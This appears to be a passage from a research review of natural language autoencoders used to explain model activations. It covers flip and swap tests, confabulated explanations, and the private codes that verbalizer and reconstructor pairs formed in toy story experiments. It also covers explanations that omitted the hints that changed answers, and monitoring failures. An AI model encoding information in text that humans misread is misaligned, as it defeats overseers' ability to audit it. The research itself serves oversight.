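The flip test changes one claim in an explanation and leaves the rest alone. If the text has a character carrying a mirror, the tester changes "mirror" to "lamp", gives both versions to the reconstructor and compares the results. Dingeto scores each version as

*r* = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos is the cosine between the rebuilt activation and the original, and the floor is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and activations they do not belong to. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the change lowers *r* by more than a set threshold, usually 0.05, the reconstruction depends on that claim. Comparing this with the truth of the claim gives four cases:

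| | Reconstruction depends on the claim | Reconstruction does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | The word carries information in its ordinary sense | The claim is correct, but the score does not reflect it |
| **Claim is false** | Possible private code | Confabulation |

A false claim can help the reconstructor without being part of a code. If the character is in a forest and the explanation has "park", the word is wrong but close enough to give any reader of English some help. The swap test checks for this by replacing the partner reconstructor with one that was not trained on the verbalizer's output. If "park" helps because parks resemble forests, it should help the new reconstructor too. If the benefit disappears while true claims still help as much as before, the word had a meaning that only the original pair shared. If true claims also help less, the new reconstructor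 may just be a worse reader.

The flip test is easy to get wrong. When Dingeto checked edits made by one commercial language model, only 68.4 percent changed just one claim. Most of the faulty edits also rewrote the surrounding text. This made the reconstruction appear to depend on about seven times as many claims as it did. A second model made valid edits 99.3 percent of the time, and the results below use its edits.

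### What a released NLA's score depends on

Dingeto applied the flip test to a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. Reconstructions from the explanations were good, with an average *r* of 0.84, but they depended on only 2.1 percent of the 1,517 specific claims that a language model picked out from the explanations. The figure was 4.2 percent with a looser threshold and 1.6 percent with a stricter one.

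The true share is probably higher, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive to single facts. In a control, the same score picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Redundancy may also hide some dependence. If three phrases in an explanation all point to a Korean language club, changing one leaves two for the reconstructor to use.

Larger changes show what the score does depend on:

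| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Mask the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 4% |

The reconstructor depends on the content words as a group, but on hardly any specific claim among them. Dingeto concludes that the gist of the text accounts for the score. The specific facts may not have been in the activation. After correction for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts from it about 6 percent of the time and the gist about 18 percent of the time. A verbalizer that has to write in detail about a vector with little detail in it will confabulate rather than write in a private code, and most of the details it makes up will be false and won't help the reconstructor.

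In an earlier, related test on their own NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input text instead of changing them. Šekrst and Geld report that deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and that deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. If these NLAs had relied heavily on a code, some false claims should have been among those that raised the error most when deleted, so the result is mild evidence against a code.

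Šekrst and Geld draw a less comforting conclusion from the order of the reconstruction losses. They argue that true claims do well only because they usually bring the rebuilt activation closest to the original. This would fit a result in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, where an NLA warm-started on implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one.

Dingeto also tried to improve the released verbalizer by rewarding it for claims that the reconstruction depends on. Two training methods raised this reward, but the independent flip test showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units being scored. Choosing the most truthful of five sampled explanations only reduced the share of false claims from 74.7 to 68.8 percent.

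### Private codes in a toy world

On web text, it can be hard to say what an activation ought to contain. Dingeto therefore built a set of very simple stories for which the answer is always known. Each story fills five blanks in a template: a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The target model was a small transformer trained from scratch on 120,000 of these stories. Dingeto recorded its activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation could not contain the last two.

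The verbalizer and reconstructor started from a language model with half a billion parameters. In a warm start, both trained on accurate descriptions of whole stories. The reconstructor then learned from the verbalizer's text, and the verbalizer learned from whichever of its samples gave the best reconstructions.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94:

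| Detail | In the story | In the explanation | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Anyone who trusted this explanation would be wrong about four of its five details. The reconstructor barely used the one true detail and relied most on "paint", which is false and concerns something that had not yet happened when the activation was recorded.

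Private codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with a similar marketplace scenario. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. When Dingeto used an independent reconstructor, reliance on the coded wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect on the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor was not simply bad at using claims. Another independent reconstructor, trained on sentences that phrased and ordered the details differently, gave nearly the same results.

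The codes also appeared where there was something true to report. In the marketplace scenario, a probe could recover some details from the activation 55 to 72 percent of the time, but the verbalizer output them correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time.

Several features of the sandbox probably made codes easy to form. The warm start taught the verbalizer to fill all five blanks, although the activation could hold at most three of the answers. At least two words in every explanation therefore carried no information about the activation, and training could use them in any way that helped the reconstructor. Swapping one noun for another in a fixed template also leaves the sentence fluent. Dingeto mentions no KL penalty in the sandbox training, and even if there had been one, it would have penalized a single-word swap only slightly. The experiment shows that the standard reward and a readable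 warm start are not enough to prevent a code, but it leaves open how often codes form when a verbalizer writes whole paragraphs about real text.

### Training the target model to be easier to read

Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model instead of the interpreter. An obvious method, training the target model to keep its activations close to their reconstructions, made matters worse because the model discarded details that the reconstructor could not recover. Newly trained probes could not find those details afterwards, although the model predicted text as well as before.

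Another option is to monitor the model with a fixed probe as training continues. The accuracy of these probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps. The activations still contained the information, but arranged differently, and a simple correction fitted on about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations restored the probes. Recalibration can keep a probe working, but it can't add information the model never stored.

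The method that worked is called RECAP, for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. During training, small linear predictors read the target model's activations at one layer and try to predict chosen facts about the text, such as the place in a story. The model minimises

*L* = *L*<sub>language</sub> + *w* · *L*<sub>predictors</sub>

where the first term is its ordinary loss for predicting the next token, the second is the predictors' error, and *w* sets how much that error counts. The target model's own weights change to reduce both terms, so it learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear predictor can read. Since the predictors and the model could develop a convention of their own, Dingeto measured success with new probes fitted after training.

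In the sandbox, the new probes identified the chosen details correctly every time. The language loss rose by 0.001 nats, so the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 0.1 percent on average. When Dingeto trained new NLAs on these models, the explanations gave the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. The explanation for the story about Mia now included the forest and the compass, and changing either lowered the score by more than 0.3. The ending was still wrong, but the reconstructor did not use it. In another experiment, choosing just one of the three details prevented codes altogether, though Dingeto did not establish why.

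#### A partial success on a real language model

Dingeto next applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts included whether each of 64 common content words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The table compares the resulting model with one given the same further training without the predictors. In the first row, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

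| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| How well a new probe detects the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words in the explanations that were really in the text | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the text that the explanations mentioned | 7% | 29% |

The probe's success carried over only partly to the explanations, and more than half of their words were still false. The gap between the share of words that the reconstruction depended on and the share that were true shrank from 42 to 33 percentage points, so codes may well have remained. When Dingeto compared the probe and the verbalizer at the same coverage, about 80 percent of the probe's words were correct, compared with 44 to 63 percent of the verbalizer's. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap.

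With 64 words, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by 13 to 18 percent. RECAP also has to stay on as training continues. When Dingeto continued training without the predictors, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, although applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

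A more basic limit of RECAP is that developers have to list the facts in advance. On Pythia-160M, words outside the list were no easier to read than before. For facts on the list, a probe is more reliable than the verbalizer's prose, so a developer might as well use the probe. The verbalizer's remaining use is to find things nobody thought to list, such as an unexpected motive, and RECAP does not help with those. RECAP also does not show that the model uses what it stores. When Dingeto altered the activation that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

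### Telling a true account from a near miss

A supervisor will often want to choose between two descriptions of what a model is doing. Denamganaï made this choice into a line-up test, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and about 95 real chatbot conversations for each model.

For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then made up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, it changed an account of a user creating a "reality-shifting adventure" to one about a "time-traveling adventure". Denamganaï kept an altered version only if it read naturally, its new words did not occur in the conversation, and a judge with the transcript preferred the true account whichever came first. Checking both orders mattered because the judge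 was biased towards the first option. Given two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28 percent of the time.

A reader then gets some evidence, such as an NLA explanation, and ranks the accounts. Its raw score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. But edited sentences can give themselves away, and a reader might beat 0.5 without using the evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation and reported the gain over that result:

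gain = (score with the right evidence − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

A language model acting as judge scored 0.615 with Qwen's explanations and 0.563 with explanations of other conversations. The gain of 0.052 is 12 percent of the distance from 0.563 to a perfect score of 1.

Denamganaï also ran an easier version of the test, in which the false options were true accounts of other conversations. These are the gains for Qwen:

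| Reader and evidence | Which conversation is it? | True account or edited rival? | Same, with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the explanation | 73% | 12% | 12% |
| Judge reading the transcript | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| Partner reconstructor reading the explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Linear probe reading the activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

The 2 and 5 percent gains in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that the reconstructor and the probe had responded mostly to the wording of the true accounts rather than to the facts. Gemma's explanations helped the judge more, with a gain of about 25 percent whether or not the true account was reworded, but the transcript helped far more than that.

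The explanations thus contain enough information to tell one conversation from another, but little that would distinguish a true account from a similar but false one. This agrees with Dingeto's finding that gist accounts for most of the reconstruction score. Someone who knows only that a conversation is about an adventure story can rule out one about tax, but can't tell whether the adventure involves shifting realities or time travel.

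The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair to the NLAs. A judge with the transcript had already filtered the rivals, so another judge with the same transcript was almost certain to do well. Each explanation also described a single activation, taken two tokens before the end of the conversation, and there is no reason to expect that activation to contain every detail. The weak probe result suggests much of the detail was already missing or hard to extract. An investigator would normally read explanations from many positions, which this experiment did not test.

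Other tools for reading the same activations did not do much better. Denamganaï gave the judge answers from an activation oracle prompted only with "Describe this text." The gain for Gemma was 19 percent at the layer the NLA used and 8 percent at the oracle's usual layer. The logit lens, which lists the tokens an activation would favour if it were the model's final layer, gave gains of at most 7 percent. The oracle and the NLA also described quite different things. The NLA's explanations did not support 71 percent of the concepts in the oracle's answers, and the oracle's answers did not support 84 percent of the concepts in the explanations. Both could still be right, but researchers will often be unable to use agreement between two interpreters as a check.

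### Swapping the reader of a released NLA

The explanations could have done poorly in the line-up because they gave the right details in a private code that outsiders misread. Denamganaï tested this by using reconstructors as readers. A reconstructor turns the explanation and each candidate account into activations, then ranks the accounts by how close their activations are to the explanation's. If private conventions matter, the verbalizer's partner reconstructor should do better than one from another NLA, because it has learned any conventions the verbalizer picked up.

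For Qwen's explanations, the partner reconstructor had no advantage over Gemma's. Its gain on the edited rivals was 0.3 percentage points lower, well within the margin of error. Gemma's reconstructor seemed to do better on the easier task of identifying the conversation.

Gemma's explanations gave a different result. Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12.2 points more than Qwen's, which suggests that the Gemma pair shared some convention that Qwen's reconstructor missed. When Denamganaï reworded the correct explanations, however, the difference reversed and Gemma's reconstructor did 18 points worse. It then scored lower with the correct explanations than with the wrong ones, and Denamganaï cannot explain why. The Gemma pair may have a private convention, but a result that reverses when the explanations are reworded is weak evidence for one.

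A separate experiment on Qwen's NLA measured how far the rebuilt activation moved when an outside model rewrote the explanation. On a scale where 1 is the distance to an explanation of a different activation, the typical rewrite moved it by 0.021, and shuffling the words moved it by 0.152. Denamganaï takes the second figure to mean that any convention the pair shares lies in word order rather than word choice. But word order carries meaning in ordinary English too, so shuffling would move the activation somewhat even without a private convention.

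The same experiment found two small signs of a convention. Rewrites by the outside model did somewhat more damage than equally large changes that used the verbalizer's own alternative words. Also, 5 percent of the rewrites moved the activation by more than 0.25 even though a judge considered them equivalent to the original, and a person could not identify these rewrites by reading them.

Denamganaï also cites Audrey Anurin's finding that another model's reconstructor can use a released NLA's explanations, but with a loss equivalent to undoing roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gains from reinforcement learning. Both private conventions and ordinary differences between the models could contribute to that loss.

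#### Why the toy codes may not carry over

Private codes formed every time in Dingeto's sandbox, but the evidence for them in released NLAs is weak or absent. The difference may come from the training. A released verbalizer has thousands of words available for describing real text and does not have to fill in blanks it has no information about. The standard training recipe also includes a KL penalty. The tests on released NLAs may also be less sensitive. A flip test that detects few of the claims a reconstruction depends on would also miss a code spread thinly over many words.

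Even an undetected code would not explain the main failure. The partner reconstructors would be able to decode it, yet they gained only about 18 percent for Qwen and at most 28 percent for Gemma when separating true accounts from edited rivals, and nothing measurable once the true accounts were reworded. Comparing activations by cosine might discard a little of the relevant information, but the simpler explanation is that no reader could have recovered the details because the text either omitted them or mixed them with false ones.

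Developers should therefore focus on rewarding accurate claims before trying to keep the verbalizer's English stable. Stable English would do little for explanations that already use English normally but get the facts wrong. Bazzani and Mossing found that a short final phase of training with this kind of reward made claims about the text more accurate.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

A supervisor can learn what a conversation was about from the transcript. An NLA would be more valuable if it could report something the transcript leaves open, such as why the model gave a particular answer. Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured option D. Other hints were hidden in answer metadata or grading code, or presented as information from unauthorized access.

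The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. Denamganaï first asked each question without a hint. Suppose the model chose B, then switched to D when a hint pointed to D. The hint caused that answer. In a matching control, the same hint pointed to B and the model stayed with B. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the hinted letter, so only the earlier run without a hint shows which answer the hint caused.

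The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints often pointed to the right one. A reader who knew the subject could therefore do well by blaming the hint whenever the hinted option was wrong. To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored the readers on questions where every hint pointed to a wrong option.

The activation just before the answer contained some of the relevant information. On general-knowledge questions, a linear probe separated the two cases with a score of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, where guessing scores 0.5. Denamganaï chose this position because the probe did best there on Qwen, so the Qwen figure may be slightly too high. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No reader of the explanations gained more than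 8 percent, and the oracle and the logit lens did no better.

Neither the flip test nor the swap test could have caught this failure, because both check only the words in the explanation, and the explanation left out the important fact.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Each prompt contained 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. A judge read an explanation of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Changes to the NLA that improved results on most of their other tests did not help on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than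 the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Denamganaï's probe shows that at least some of this information can be present in the activation, and the disagreement may be partly due to where the activation was read. Bazzani and Mossing read it at the mark itself. When Denamganaï tried the last token of the hint, the probe did little better than chance. The explanations there mentioned the hint, but in the same way whether or not it changed the answer. In these experiments, the explanations no longer mentioned the hint by the point where its effect could be read from the activation.

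## How further training changes the truth and readability of explanations

An NLA's reconstructions improve with further training, but its explanations may get worse for a human reader, because they can carry more information while becoming less true or less clear. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation usefully conveys that the passage reveals someone's real name, but it gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are false, and a reader has to work out why there are three.

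Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations from their Claude NLAs became more informative during training but less well written, while the share of false claims stayed roughly the same. Later studies of smaller open models support the findings about informativeness and writing, but not the one about false claims.

### More informative, mostly at the start

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs with Anthropic's recipe on the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They then used a separate language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges. The utility judge answered questions about the source text from the explanation alone. The source-support judge compared the explanation's claims with the source text. The writing judge was given only the explanation and counted its defects.

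The utility judge did well on broad questions such as topic, tense and sentiment, answering 78 to 84 percent correctly for the retrained NLAs. For a harder test, the researchers paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question. If one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other that Bob lent Alice a book, an explanation that mentions only a loan doesn't help. They measured

log [ *p*(correct answer | right explanation) / *p*(correct answer | explanation of the similar text) ]

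which is zero when the explanation adds nothing beyond what the two texts share. The average rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training updates.

The judge gave the correct answer a probability of 50 percent without an explanation. The right explanation typically raised this to 60 to 67 percent after the warm start, and to 68 to 82 percent later in training. Plenty of errors remained, and the improvement levelled off after about 200 of the 1,600 updates.

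Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar early jump on Qwen3-8B. They followed 12 training runs, three for each of four versions of the recipe, for 500 iterations. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 iterations, but after that the results diverged:

| After iteration 100 | What the explanations had to reveal |
|---|---|
| Kept improving for most of training | A secret word; a concept the researchers had added to the activations |
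| Stayed flat | Whether a hint caused a wrong answer; a blogger's age |
| Declined | The period in which a book was written; a technique for solving a maths problem |

The reconstruction reward was still improving while the last two scores fell. The explanations had contained this information earlier, so the activations must hold at least some of it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that it contributes too little to reconstruction, and that training replaces it with information that contributes more. An explanation in their set-up is limited to 150 tokens, so anything added has to displace something else.

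The maths result is weaker evidence than the book result because the judge gave credit for any technique that could plausibly have produced the model's answer, so the decline may partly reflect fewer lucky guesses. But the score for the books' periods, which were known, also fell. A developer who keeps the version with the highest FVE could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool than an earlier version from the same run.

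### Less true and less clear

In a 2026 study of warm starts, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and a fifth of the usual number of documents. They had Claude Opus 4.8 split explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim against the text. The share of claims that were true of the text, which they call "plausible," fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end of training.

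Lek and colleagues also found that false or unsupported claims became more common. Their source-support judge counted claims that the source contradicted or did not support, ignoring predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation. In their retrained NLAs, the share of such claims rose by up to 11 percentage points, to between 78 and 84 percent. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the share ranged from 76 to 93 percent.

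The writing judge checked each explanation for unclear wording, internal contradictions, and repetition or filler, and had to quote the exact words at fault for each defect. Training added between 0.71 and 1.00 defects per explanation. In one of Zhang and Turner's examples, a text about weight training breaks off at "manual exer". Their normally trained NLA wrote of "requiring an exercer" and suggested the continuation "exerise combination".

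Lek and colleagues combined falsehood and bad writing in one index,

*I* = ½ (*R*/*R*₀ + *D*/*D*₀)

where *R* is the share of bad claims, *D* is the number of writing defects per explanation, and *R*₀ and *D*₀ are their values after the warm start. As training went on, the index rose with the FVE. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations don't show that one trend causes the other, since any two quantities that rise steadily during a training run will be strongly correlated. Most of the increase in the index must also come from worse writing, because writing defects roughly doubled, while the share of bad claims started so high that it could grow by only about a sixth. Lek and colleagues leave open whether reconstruction can improve without making the explanations worse.

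### Why the first study found a flat rate

Part of the disagreement may be about the size of the increase. The largest increase that Lek and colleagues found was 11 points. An increase of only a few percentage points, measured by an imperfect judge, could easily look "roughly flat".

The target models also differ. Zhang and Turner report that, in Anthropic's study, the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were true 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for named entities, and 24 percent for details. All three figures are far above the 7.6 percent for Zhang and Turner's own NLA, although it had the higher FVE. Model size may be one reason, since among the released NLAs, the two for the largest models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, had the smallest share of bad claims. The online post *some observations about nla explanations* also finds the Claude explanations much better. It suggests that Claude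 is a more capable verbalizer and that Anthropic's undisclosed training algorithm for the Claude NLAs may work better than GRPO.

The studies also used different judges and scoring rules. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to analyse false claims, and note that it sometimes put claims in the wrong category. Zhang and Turner told their judge to give partial credit but to score nonsensical claims as zero. More claims become nonsensical as the writing deteriorates, so the fall from 21 to 7.6 percent may partly reflect a loss of clarity rather than truth.

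Training could also lower the share of true claims by changing the kinds of claims an explanation makes. At the rates for Opus 4.6, if half of an explanation's claims were about themes and half about details, 44 percent would be true. If training made the explanation more specific, so that only a quarter of its claims were about themes, the figure would drop to 34 percent, although neither kind of claim had become less reliable. None of the studies separates this effect from a real decline in accuracy.

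Training seems to make false claims more common in small open models, and the Claude results seem too different in method to confirm or contradict this. Lek and colleagues could not exactly repeat Anthropic's evaluation because its code is unreleased. None of these measurements shows that reconstruction training makes an NLA started in the usual way more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected that it might, because deleting true claims damages reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

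### How false text can rebuild an activation

Zhang and Turner changed the warm start to find out which kinds of text reinforcement learning would remove. In one version, every example explanation ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its output. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 iterations, about an eighth of the training.

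The researchers then asked Claude to write a love of Carthage into the content of each example, which they expected to be harder to remove. One example compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 iterations, only 9 percent of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6 percent did. At the end there were two mentions in 1,000 explanations, one of them about Carthage College, and neither was affectionate.

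If the model that writes the warm-start examples has a bias toward including the same remark in every explanation, training will probably remove that bias. Such a remark doesn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another, and it uses up tokens that could.

False claims are different, because they can vary with the activation. In the third version, Claude wrote examples that were related to the text but false. One said that a Latin American textile craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. When the reconstructor learned from Claude's false examples, it reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal examples. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap:

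| Warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal explanations | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False explanations | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

An NLA can thus reconstruct activations almost as well when over 99 percent of its claims are false. Training moved the false explanations only very slightly towards the truth. The KL penalty may be partly why the shift was so small, because here it would have kept the verbalizer close to the false examples. The experiment therefore can't show how far the reward alone would have moved the explanations.

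Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons for the high FVE. The first is that a few true details account for most of it. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. Both NLAs also nearly always quoted them correctly. Both explanations of the weight-training text correctly identified the final fragment, "exer".

Explanations from the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B usually have three paragraphs, which cover the kind of document, the surrounding context and the last token, in that order. *some observations about nla explanations* describes an experiment in which removing the first two paragraphs before reconstruction did little harm, but removing the last one caused a much larger error. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on examples containing only the final paragraph, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 in a shorter run.

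*nla explanations can be shortened without harming* suggests that much of the remaining text is dispensable. It trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and subtracted a small penalty from the reward for each token. A light penalty made explanations 28 percent shorter with almost no change in FVE, and twice that penalty made them about 40 percent shorter and lowered FVE by only 0.015. Some of the reduction came from terser wording, so the figures do not show how many claims were unnecessary. Under the heaviest penalty, the verbalizer mostly repeated the last few words of the input and sometimes wrote nothing.

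The second explanation is that the claims are false in a consistent way. Claude may invent different things for different kinds of text, and the reconstructor could learn to infer the text from what Claude invented. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on number sequences the other model wrote. If this happens in NLAs, the false text would work like the private codes that Dingeto found in toy stories, except that the pair would have learned the code from its examples instead of inventing it.

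The evidence for the role of the last token makes it more likely that the first explanation accounts for most of the score, though the second could still contribute a smaller part. A swap test with a reconstructor trained on normal explanations would help distinguish them.

### Changing what the reward measures

If the reward does not depend on whether an explanation is true, developers can make it measure information better or have it reward truth directly, and researchers have tried both.

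#### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues start from a weakness in the usual reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

The explanation "horizontal" is informative because it rules out half the possible directions, but it doesn't lower the reconstructor's average squared error. The reconstructor must return a single direction. If it returns "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 2. Returning "left" or "up" also gives an average of 2, as does any guess made without an explanation.

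In general, the lowest average error a reconstructor can achieve for an explanation *z* is

2 − 2‖**μ**(*z*)‖

where **μ**(*z*) is the average of the activations that might have produced *z*. Information that leaves this average unchanged cannot raise the best possible reward, however useful it might be to a person.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a different task. Along with the explanation, it receives a copy of the activation mixed with random noise, and has to work out what the noise was. Suppose the true activation points right, and the noisy copy lies about midway between right and up. Without an explanation, the reconstructor has to hedge between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate improves. The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

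*R*(**h**, *z*) = −½ ∫ E‖**ε** − **ε̂**(**h**<sub>λ</sub>, λ, *z*)‖² dλ

Here **ε** is the noise, **ε̂** is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and **h**<sub>λ</sub> is the noisy activation. The level λ ranges from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation. With an ideal reconstructor, "horizontal" raises the average reward by about log 2, or one bit, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

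The table compares the two rewards on the same target models. "Questions answered" is the utility judge's accuracy on the broad questions about the source text.

| Target model | Reward | Questions answered | Bad claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
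| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA produced fewer bad claims and clearer writing in every case, with about the same amount of usable information. But well over half of its claims were still bad. Over the second half of training, the share of bad claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the method mainly prevented the usual deterioration.

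The richer reward may not be the cause of the improvement. It does not check whether claims are true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it could still favour unsupported wording. They also scored Flow-NLA's explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, while the usual method uses the current one, and this smoother scoring might reduce odd wording by itself. Most of the gain in information also comes early in training, so a method that simply changed the verbalizer less after that point could match the usual NLA on usefulness and still produce better-written explanations. Comparing Flow-NLA with a usual NLA from an earlier stage of training would test this last explanation.

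#### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth directly. They first gave the verbalizer more to work with: activations from 28 layers at the position being explained, and a learned summary of the activations at earlier positions. These two extensions improved several auditing scores. The one aimed at false claims came after 500 iterations of ordinary training, in a final phase of 50 iterations. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and four possible continuations of it, then gave each explanation an accuracy score *s* from 1 to 9. The reward became

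reconstruction reward + β(*s* − 5)/4

so the best score added β and the worst subtracted it. The researchers chose β so that truth accounted for about half the variation in the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only notable loss was in detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. One source text announced a Korean language programme's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for truth from the beginning described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely" in a university setting, which is true but gives an investigator less information. By contrast, the short final phase increased vagueness only slightly,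 from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by giving separate rewards for recovering the gist, details and wording of the source text. With this training, a 4-billion-parameter model decoded activations from larger models better than existing interpreters built from those larger models.

With all rewards of this kind, a judge can check claims about the text, which a supervisor can usually read anyway, but not claims about what the model was thinking. Bazzani and Mossing therefore told their judge to give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's thinking. Lek and colleagues avoided supervision from the source text because it could steer explanations away from information that only the activation contains. If an NLA becomes accurate about the text, people may also start to trust its claims about the model's motives,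 even though training has not made those claims more reliable.

### Drift or a different failure

Most of what these studies found is not drift towards a representation only machines can read. The utility judge was an outside model that had never trained with the verbalizer, and it got more information from the explanations as training went on. If the pair had been moving towards a private code, an outsider should have understood less. The false names in the Jonn Hart example also keep their ordinary meaning, so they are confabulation. A stronger KL penalty would not fix confabulation, because 79 percent of the claims from Zhang and Turner's normal NLA were already implausible before reinforcement learning.

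The decline in writing is closer to drift, because fragments, repetition and contradictory versions of one fact resemble the structural drift that Lazaridou and colleagues saw in image captions. A language model may cope with these flaws better than a person does, so DeepSeek's rising scores don't show that human readers were learning more. Lek and colleagues used only automated judges, so their results can't settle whether human readers were. Giving people explanations from early and late in NLA training, as Lazaridou and colleagues did with captions, would show whether human readers get the extra information.

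## Explanations that no human needs to read

In the experiments described so far, an explanation that people can't read counts as a failure. Some researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also published the hidden-encoding counterexample, disagree. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) expect neural networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. They want to explain these structures in a formal language, and the explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would read the explanation, and a person would read only the algorithm's output, a number such as the probability that the network does something catastrophic.

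An NLA can develop a private code because its reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes, so training can change what the words mean to both. If a fixed algorithm reads a formal explanation instead, each symbol keeps the meaning its designers gave it, and a private code can't develop in this way. But someone still has to find the explanation, and the resulting number has to measure something people care about.

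### Estimating failures that almost never happen

Suppose developers have a "catastrophe detector", a program that labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average label over all the inputs the model might receive is the probability of a catastrophe. Developers could estimate this probability by running the model on random inputs, but if it is one in a billion, a million runs will almost certainly produce no catastrophes.

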